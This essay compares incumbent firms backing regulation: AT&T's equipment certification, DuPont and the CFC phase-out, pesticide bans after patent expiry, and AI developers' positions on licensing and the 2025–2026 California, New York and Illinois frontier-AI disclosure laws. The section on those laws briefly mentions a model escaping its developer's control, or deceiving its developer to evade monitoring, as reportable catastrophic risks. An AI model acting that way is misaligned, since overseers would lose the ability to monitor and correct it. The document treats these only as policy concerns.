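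The table lists the main hazards from *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, the National Academy of Sciences' chapter on them. The last column gives the matching limits from the FCC's later rules, as the FCC summarised them in 1997.

| Hazard | Who would suffer | Later limit on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty device puts mains electricity on the line | Workers who handle the wires | Hazardous voltage, leakage current |
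| A device sends too strong a signal | Other users of the same long-distance system | Signal power |
| A device upsets the electrical balance between a line's two wires | Users of neighbouring wires in the cable | Longitudinal balance |
| The network mistakes a stray tone for one of its own signals | The billing system, and callers who get cut off | Signal power, billing protection |

Mains electricity entering the telephone lines was the gravest danger. Repairers worked barehanded on cables of up to 2,700 pairs of wires because the work was too fine for rubber gloves. The existing protective devices usually would not react to 110 volts, which can kill. But the panel thought this was perhaps the easiest hazard to guard against, because the current could enter only where the customer's device met the line.

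Long-distance systems amplified many calls together, so one excessively strong signal could add noise to all of them. People talking had no reason to exceed the power limit, but computer users did, because a stronger signal meant fewer errors in their own data, even though it added noise for everyone else. Informing these customers would not have solved the problem, because they benefited from exceeding the limit.

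The limit came from a short calculation. Noise was lowest relative to the signal when each channel carried a long-term average of about 0.025 milliwatts. Because callers take turns speaking and some channels are idle, each user could send about 0.05 milliwatts while active. Some power was lost between the local exchange and the point where engineers measured the system, so the limit at the exchange was higher, at 0.063 milliwatts averaged over three seconds. Any competent manufacturer could design a product to stay below that limit.

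Imbalance was harder to notice. Grounding one wire of a pair increased interference with neighbouring lines by 20 decibels, or a hundredfold in power. The customer's own service might still seem normal, so the fault could go untraced for a long time.

The panel concluded that people with "normal technical competencies" could understand the hazards and act on them. Either AT&T's protective arrangements or a set of standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance would protect the network, and the FCC could also combine the two. The National Academy of Sciences found no technical reason why either should hold back innovation much, and said that certification would give users more room to innovate. It left the choice to others because that decision involved economics and industry structure.

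The panel's membership makes it hard to dismiss this support for certification as hostility to AT&T, but it is also a reason to scrutinize the panel's approval of AT&T's limits more closely. Some limits on high frequencies were partly meant to protect Picturephone, AT&T's video telephone, and a new Bell system for local lines that was not yet in wide use. A technical standard can therefore protect an incumbent's plans as well as its present customers. But a competitor can meet a published limit without asking the incumbent for permission or renting anything from it.

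### Certification open to any manufacturer

AT&T and many state regulators continued to resist. The state regulators' national association asked AT&T for data and studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment. In April 1973 it reported that such equipment had worsened telephone service, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. The history adds that AT&T hoped to support the regulators' concerns and ideally reverse the Carterfone decision. A count of faults cannot by itself show that customers' equipment was worse than AT&T's, because AT&T's equipment also broke down.

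The FCC adopted a registration programme in 1975, as Part 68 of its rules, and extended it to ordinary telephones the next year. Lawsuits delayed the programme until 1977. To register a product, a manufacturer applied to the FCC and showed that the product met the published limits. The FCC gave public notice of the application and could later revoke a registration. Customers could plug registered equipment straight into the line, without AT&T's connecting arrangement. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) also refers to registered protective circuitry, so a manufacturer could use a protective device other than AT&T's.

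Part 68 also says what counts as harm. The current text in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, has four items:

- electrical danger to telephone companies' workers
- damage to the companies' equipment
- malfunction of their billing equipment
- worse service for anyone except the user and the other party to the call

The exception in the last item rules out the objection to the Hush-A-Phone that the FCC had once upheld. Without a definition like this, a telephone company could have called almost any inconvenience a harm to the network.

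Compliance still cost money, and tests, like drug trials, are a fixed cost that is hardest on small firms. But a manufacturer paid for the tests only once per design, whereas customers had needed a connecting arrangement from the telephone company for each connection. The limits also let manufacturers build the protection into their products, which was probably cheaper.

The evidence on network harm is indirect. In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC handed the writing of technical criteria and the approval of equipment to private bodies, expecting to save time and money without measurably increasing the risk to the network. Manufacturers can now get a certificate from a private certification body or, as the FCC explains, test and certify their own products. The agency also wanted to reduce its own workload,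 but it probably would not have gone this far if registered equipment had often damaged the network over the previous 25 years. A comparison of injuries and faults before and after 1977 would be better evidence.

The effect on entry is clearer. The telephone company in Arizona used to have a monopoly on customers' equipment, and a state commission regulated the charges (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1982). After 1977 customers could buy telephones, answering machines and modems in shops from many companies. By 1997 the main trade association for telecommunications equipment had more than 570 members, according to the FCC, though not all of them made devices for telephone lines.

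Electronics were getting cheaper, so some of these companies would have appeared anyway, and it is hard to say how much certification lowered prices. Certification did at least let customers buy a telephone outright instead of renting one indefinitely, and competition among sellers probably lowered prices further.

### What AT&T's choice of remedy shows

The hazards justified certification as well as AT&T's control, so we cannot infer from them alone whether AT&T wanted safety or protection from competitors. The details of its rules are better evidence. The original ban covered a cup that did no physical damage, and the later tariff required a connecting arrangement even for equipment that met AT&T's own technical limits.

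The connecting arrangement still does not prove bad faith, because concern for safety alone might have led to much the same tariff as concern for market share alone. In 1969 there was no certification programme, and customers would have blamed AT&T for bad service whoever caused it. A cautious engineer could reasonably have preferred a buffer on every line to the promises of hundreds of manufacturers, especially since even a certified product can be dangerous if installed badly.

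They had less reason to agree after 1970. The panel had found that certification could protect the network without giving AT&T control over its competitors' products, so a company concerned only with safety could have helped write the standards and dropped the connecting arrangement. AT&T instead spent years defending its position. It had other arguments, such as that equipment rentals helped keep local telephone service cheap, but these were about who should pay for the network, not its safety.

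This comparison was possible because engineers could measure the danger in volts and milliwatts and test for it where the equipment connected to the line. Some of the dangers people fear from AI cannot yet be specified that precisely. In those cases, a regulator has no open standard to offer as an alternative to the incumbent's control, and the incumbent's demand for that control is much harder to judge.

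## Chemical makers that supported bans on their own products

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer. It fought controls on them for more than a decade, supported an international limit in 1986, and promised in 1988 to stop making them. DuPont expected to profit from the change, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Pesticide companies have also asked regulators to ban products they had developed, mostly older ones whose patents had expired, but the safety gain in those cases is much harder to find.

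### DuPont's defence of CFCs

DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon. They were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the process, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

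DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence. It joined other companies in putting $3 million to $5 million into academic research, and it pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. But Greenpeace's *Du Pont* cites a 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

Consumer companies acted before the government did. Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1975 and others followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned most aerosol uses, while European governments let their own producers carry on. Because the United States acted alone, American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. They were also left with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than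 ten years.

DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but each was either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to oppose the proposal. Newer reports soon lowered the prediction to 2 to 4 percent, the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

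### The turn to an international limit

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. No model had predicted it, and researchers disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, found that if CFC production kept growing by several percent a year, there would be significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. The company's internal assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, senior management agreed, and DuPont announced the policy in September.

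This was far less than the EPA wanted. Its officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating, and they later pushed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required a 50 percent cut by 2000, and DuPont supported it once American officials could assure the company that the terms gave European producers no advantage.

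The evidence grew stronger within months. Research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Less than a week later DuPont announced that it would end CFC production altogether. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end theirs by 2000.

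### Science, regulation or profit

DuPont attributed the 1988 decision to science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think management had in effect decided in 1986, so there was little left to discuss. Science doesn't fully explain the 1986 change either. DuPont had organised against regulation in 1980, when the official prediction of ozone loss was large, and it changed its mind while scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic hole.

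There is better evidence that the companies feared American regulation. Steed and the head of the industry alliance both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Under domestic rules alone, European producers would have kept selling what American ones could not, as they did in the 1970s. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, which is what the large American banks wanted from the Basel Accord. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits from people with skin cancer, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not mention liability among its motives.

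DuPont also had a commercial reason. Maxwell and Briscoe give no profit figures, but they report that the two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s and that large customers got substantial discounts. The substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, a company could sell one-fifth as much and take in the same revenue, though the substitutes also cost more to make. Each substitute required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so there would be few competitors.

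Nobody would pay such prices while CFCs were legal, so this market could exist only if governments created it. Joseph Glass, a DuPont director quoted in Felix Grey's *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, said that the world bought $3 billion of CFCs and that, with 70 percent of that about to disappear, there was "tremendous market potential".

DuPont's lead in substitutes was smaller than this suggests. The company had made only limited progress before it stopped funding the work, though European producers suspected a secret breakthrough. Its officials denied that expiring patents had influenced them. DuPont seems to have bet more on its ability to develop new chemicals than on anything it already owned.

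The weak profits and possible substitutes dated from the late 1970s, but DuPont did not ask for limits then. New evidence and political pressure in 1985 and 1986 probably determined when it changed sides. The prospect of a better business made supporting limits more attractive than another long fight.

### A model of the polluter that asks for a rule

Grey modeled this kind of lobbying with two polluting firms, each of which can pay for a clean technology or keep its old one. Both firms then lobby the government over how high to set a tax on emissions. Competition can lead one firm to adopt the clean technology and lobby for a high tax, which takes customers from its rival, while the rival keeps polluting and lobbies against the tax.

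The two decisions depend on each other, as an invented example shows. Suppose each unit of pollution does $10 of harm. Economists would usually recommend a tax of $10 per unit, known as the Pigouvian tax. A clean factory costs $100 million, and at a $10 tax it would win sales worth $80 million from the rival, so neither firm builds one. At a $13 tax, the extra sales would be worth $120 million, so a firm that expects its lobbying to raise the tax to $13 builds the factory. Without that firm's support, the government might not have been able to pass any tax.

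The public gets a cleaner industry in this example, but the rule is stricter than the harm justifies. In Grey's model, this excess strictness grows as the government becomes more open to lobbying.

DuPont fits the model only in part. European producers resisted, as the model predicts for the firm with the old technology. But the model also predicts that DuPont would push for a limit that was too strict, and DuPont first asked for a weaker limit than the EPA wanted. DuPont came closer to the prediction in 1991, when its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up. President Bush then moved the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. Even that deadline wasn't obviously too strict, given how much damage scientists had found by then.

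### Who paid, and who could still compete

Buyers paid several times more for the substitutes than for CFCs, but refrigerators and air conditioners cost little more because CFCs were such a small part of their cost. Companies with billions of dollars of existing equipment worried more about whether they could still get CFCs to service it.

The result of the bans looks much like entrenchment. Small producers lost the most, especially in developing countries, because they could not make the new chemicals. Governments rejected a proposal to make the large companies license their technology, although rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than six major producers among the winners. Each planned to specialise in different compounds, which would limit competition further.

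DuPont's customers did not have to buy its substitutes, though, because the treaty restricted harmful chemicals without prescribing replacements. Sales to electronics manufacturers were the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and it wanted to sell these customers a substitute. Instead of waiting for it, they learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Many makers of aerosols and foam also switched to unrelated chemicals.

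American policy later went against DuPont's interests as well. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers could make on scarce CFCs. It also limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that do less damage to ozone. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations came to have a "pervasive, even hegemonic" influence over ozone policy. These defeats suggest that DuPont, at least, did not have that much influence.

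### The recovery of the ozone layer

The latest full edition of the UN-backed scientific assessment, which appears every four years, came out in 2022. It confirmed that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports. If current policies continue, the assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

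The clearest sign that the treaty worked is the fall in the chemicals' concentration in the Antarctic stratosphere. It peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Production had been growing before the treaty, and no natural process would have reversed the build-up while production continued.

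The size of the hole in any one year is a poorer guide, because it depends on the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, after unusually strong polar winds. It covered an average of about 9.6 million square miles during the peak season. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000 (NOAA, 2026).

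Industry also kept an exemption that now looks like a mistake. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. About 3.6 percent now escapes, and this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at current rates these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

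The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). So the companies that gained from the first ban did not get permanent protection for the replacements they sold.

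DuPont's share of the credit is uncertain. If Steed was right that strict American rules were coming anyway, the company's support may have slowed the phase-out in the United States while extending it to the rest of the world. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so the wider phase-out was probably worth the delay.

### Pesticides whose patents have expired

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had patented and once sold exclusively. Perlman (2019) argues in *For Safety or Profit?* that such requests are mostly strategic. When a patent expires, other companies can sell cheap generic copies, and the original maker often has a newer patented product for the same job. Suppose the maker earns $5 million a year from the old pesticide, and a ban would bring it $30 million a year from farmers who switch to the new one. The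 maker would gain $25 million a year from the ban whether or not the old pesticide is dangerous.

The tactic works because regulators depend on companies for data about risk. A company can reveal damaging information about its old product. It can also support periodic reviews that treat a pesticide as dangerous unless somebody proves it safe. Under such reviews, it only has to withhold favourable data, which is less embarrassing than denouncing a product it sold for years.

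Perlman, a political scientist, studied changes from 1996 to 2015 in American "tolerances", the government's limits on pesticide residues on food. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Regulators were more likely to tighten or revoke tolerances for older, less profitable products.

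Perlman also found that pesticide companies petitioned for stricter standards on products whose patents had expired and for looser standards on those still under patent. Farm groups were no more likely to seek stricter standards for off-patent products than for patented ones. Congressional testimony showed that innovative companies had lobbied for the system of reviews, while generic producers opposed it.

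Drug companies seem to use the tactic much less. When a company stops selling a drug, the FDA may have to decide whether the reason was safety or effectiveness. If it was, the agency will not approve generic copies. Gary Winslett's review, *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk* (2024), reports that companies behaved as Perlman's theory predicts in nine of about 200 such cases since 2000, and got the decision they wanted in three. Perlman accepts that fear for their reputation holds companies back. Harm from a drug is also easier to trace to its cause than harm from a pesticide.

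An innocent explanation for the pesticide findings is hard to rule out. Toxicologists know more than they did when the older products came out, and a company may know of hazards that Perlman's safety measures miss. The comparison with farmers is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because farmers benefit from cheap pesticides and much of the harm falls on other people. Winslett's main criticism is also that Perlman does not test rival explanations directly enough. But better science would not explain why the same companies want looser standards for their patented products. And if a company reveals a real hazard only after its patent expires, the public has gone unprotected for years.

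The stricter standards harm farmers who lose a cheap pesticide and the generic manufacturers who supplied them. Argentina complained at the World Trade Organization in 2007 that rich countries' residue limits hurt farmers who could not afford the newer products. The standards fairly clearly reduce market entry, because generic companies lose a market just when the end of the patent should have opened it to them. The effect on safety is less clear, because Perlman's data cover changes in the standards and offer little evidence of how many people or animals were better off.

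### Why the CFC ban is the stronger case

DuPont and the pesticide companies both stood to profit from removing an old product, and in both cases small rivals could not readily make the new products, at least at first. But CFC users found replacements that no chemical company controlled, and regulators later restricted DuPont's own substitutes, whereas a farmer who loses a generic pesticide may have to buy a replacement from the company that asked for the ban.

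The safety gain from ending CFCs was also large enough to outweigh a substantial loss of competition, because the whole world shares one ozone layer and the damage would have continued for decades after production stopped. Some pesticide bans may justify a loss of competition too, but each should be judged on evidence about the product and whatever farmers will use in its place.

The most important difference is who collected the evidence. Public scientists measured ozone and chlorine with their own instruments, so anyone could check DuPont's account of the danger. The company declared in 1979 that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected", and British researchers in Antarctica later found the ozone hole. A pesticide regulator, by contrast, gets much of its evidence from the manufacturers, who can decide which hazards to report and when.

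## AI companies and disclosure laws, from the licensing call of 2023 to state laws of 2025 and 2026

Congress never acted on Altman's 2023 request to license AI systems, and the first American laws on frontier models, the most capable of their time, came from the states. California passed one in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. These disclosure laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but developers don't need permission to release a model. The laws probably cost the leading companies little, and it is too early to know whether they prevent accidents.

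### The call for a licensing agency

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some level of capability. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* reports that the proposal included independent audits as well as a licensing agency.

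Critics suspected regulatory capture, a charge that Tech.co's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* raised. A licence is a strong barrier to entry because newcomers cannot sell without one, and OpenAI already had a leading model and money for lawyers and tests. Even an honest agency might have favoured OpenAI, since Carpenter's model of drug approval predicts that regulators move faster on applications from companies they know.

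Altman anticipated the objection, telling the senators that the licence was meant for much more capable future models and warning against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. A high threshold would spare most start-ups, but a start-up would cross it about when its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's, which is when OpenAI would gain most from a barrier.

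Quartz had a simpler explanation, that a company facing regulation "might as well seem welcoming to change and help mold it". This resembles Olney's advice to the railroads in 1892. Congress did not create the agency, so the proposal was never really tested. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted his tone with that of his earlier testimony.

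### Resistance in Europe and California

Eight days after the 2023 hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, a broad law that the EU was still negotiating. He withdrew the remark within days. Time magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. OpenAI was therefore seeking lighter rules for products it was already selling. This does not strictly contradict Altman's testimony, since he wanted licences for models more powerful than GPT-3.

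Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, quote similar findings from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concluded from documents it obtained that technology companies had "reduced safety obligations" and won exemptions for some of their main AI products. Some governments also wanted lighter rules for their own AI companies, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying changed. The two influences can also overlap. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI company Mistral.

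In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which resembled parts of Altman's proposal. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Google and Meta opposed it too, and Meta warned that it would discourage the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before harm had happened. After the legislature made many of those changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin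 Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out large models when small ones could also be dangerous.

Three of the four companies fought SB 1047, although a company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers from developing frontier models might have welcomed it, because audits and safety plans are largely fixed costs. The three may have liked the barrier to entry but disliked the liability more, since the largest companies have the most users and the most to lose in court. OpenAI's preference for a federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, but Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice the alternative to SB 1047 was no law.

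### What the three state laws require

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, the law Newsom signed a year later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53's definitions. All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They put most duties on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

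The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
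- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that was already public in a similar form does not count.

SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Developers below $500 million in revenue only have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's fines for breaking these disclosure rules apply only to large developers.

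The table shows the main differences between the laws. It draws on the law firm Davis Polk for New York and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
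| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, the reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York also exempts academic institutions, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

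None of the laws sets an acceptable level of risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and the state can fine a developer for breaking the framework it wrote, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Large banks were in a similar position when regulators let them estimate the risks that determined their capital requirements.

The Illinois audit only partly solves this problem. The auditor must be financially independent of the developer and may see unredacted documents, but it checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could do everything its framework promised and still release a dangerous model. He still called the law "a huge step forward" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

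The definition of a reportable incident has a larger gap. SB 53's provision on stolen frontier model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Its provision on loss of control over a model has the same condition. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many near misses that a regulator could learn from would therefore go unreported.

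### Who supported the laws and who weakened them

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI instead sent Newsom an open letter asking him to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. Trade groups such as the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against the bill.

The legislature softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the changes, which included limiting some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm and excusing false statements made in good faith. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited the framework requirement to large developers, so some of the changes protected smaller companies.

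Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it close to SB 53 and passed the state senate 58 to 1. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

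The amendments also changed who bears the main duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill covered models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. The final law uses California's revenue test instead. A laboratory that spends $1 billion of investors' money on training but sells nothing would have had the full duties under the original bill, but has only the light ones under the final law. This helps new companies enter, but a lack of customers does not make the laboratory's model any safer.

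Illinois restored the audit requirement, and this time OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state senate committee that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously, and five senators opposed it.

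This support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small competitors, because the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The rivals that must also pay for it include Google and Meta, which can easily afford it. The audit could more plausibly disadvantage companies that have just crossed the threshold. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to have both the required expertise and independence, so companies that already work with outside evaluators may find it easier to comply.

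OpenAI and Anthropic also had less to lose from these laws than from SB 1047. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already established and published frameworks voluntarily. Turning that practice into law requires little change from them and prevents competitors from doing less. It could also make a stricter law seem less urgent, though Wisor and the Illinois sponsors describe SB 315 as a step towards more regulation.

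### Two studies of industry influence

Research on AI companies' influence has mostly found pressure for weaker rules and contains much less about rules that shut competitors out. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals and too little on others.

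Fifteen of the 17 experts said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting what policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These numbers measure what a small group believed before any of the three state laws existed, not how often the companies succeeded.

In 2026, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Forty-nine of the articles also contained a narrative that justified the companies' or governments' conduct. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Both are arguments against regulation, so the study mostly concerns what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, which is quite different from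 a company asking for a licensing agency.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their sample could not support such an estimate. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had chosen for their subject. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles.

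The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their disagreements, each article's two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the mechanisms, such as disregarding copyright or privacy law, are not attempts to influence regulation, so many of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

News reports are a particularly poor way to detect entrenchment, because journalists can easily report that a company called a law burdensome but will seldom learn that it privately hoped a law would burden other companies. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that companies often argue against regulation in public, but weak evidence about why some support it.

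### Campaign money and federal law

AI companies and their executives have also spent money on American elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival Public First network, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

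AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This agrees with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which reports that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves $80 million from AI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation. The totals probably overlap, so we cannot add them up.

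More than a quarter of the super PAC money went to one primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

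Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, caution that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Voters had many other reasons for their choices. The spending is good evidence of the donors' goals but weak evidence of whether they achieved them.

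This political spending also makes it harder to say what a company wants. OpenAI supported the Illinois law while its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a network that wants to override such laws. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees revolted. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Anthropic would have to obey the rules these donations support, but so would its competitors.

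Congress could still preempt the state laws, or override them with a national law. In December 2025 President Trump threatened in an executive order to sue states with "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither had become law by early December 2026, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of control in Congress.

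Federal preemption could leave companies with either one consistent rule or almost no rule. Illinois prepared for the second possibility. Its law lets developers follow a federal standard instead, but a May 2026 version, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), accepts only a standard that includes comparable audits. Congress could still override this condition.

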